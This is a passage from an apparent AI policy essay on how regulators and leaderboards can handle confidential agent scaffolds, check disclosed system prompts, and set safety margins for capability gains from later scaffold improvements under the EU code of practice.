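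Companies may also refuse to reveal a scaffold that gives them an advantage over competitors. An approver doesn't need the scaffold to be published in full to approve a product. It can test the scaffold in confidence, keep a digital fingerprint of the files, and check that customers receive the same version. The European Commission takes a similar approach, in which the AI Office receives largely unredacted reports and the public gets a summary without commercial secrets. But outside readers can't interpret a comparison of models if the scaffold is secret, so a leaderboard can reasonably refuse such an entry or list it separately.

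Confidential disclosures also need checking. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes asking whether a company has supplied the system prompt for every system that uses its model, and comparing those prompts with any that outsiders have extracted.

The hardest objection is that scaffolds improve after the test. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated method of revising scaffolds that raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%, with no change to the model. OpenAI's two changes of setting added 25 points on ARC-AGI-3. An assessor who had allowed for a gain of 7 points would have greatly underestimated the second improvement.

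Signatories of the Code have to add a safety margin that accounts for later improvements, possible underestimates and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. They also have to update their reports when a model's tools or uses change materially. If a deliberate change requires a new assessment, they have to finish the assessment before releasing the change. They generally have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months. Engineers have long used safety margins for bridges, and the idea didn't come from 4E thinking. Assessors could set the margin for AI more reliably if they recorded how far results with later scaffolds exceeded the original results. The margin matters most for a model whose weights are public, because its developer can't withdraw it when someone builds a better scaffold.
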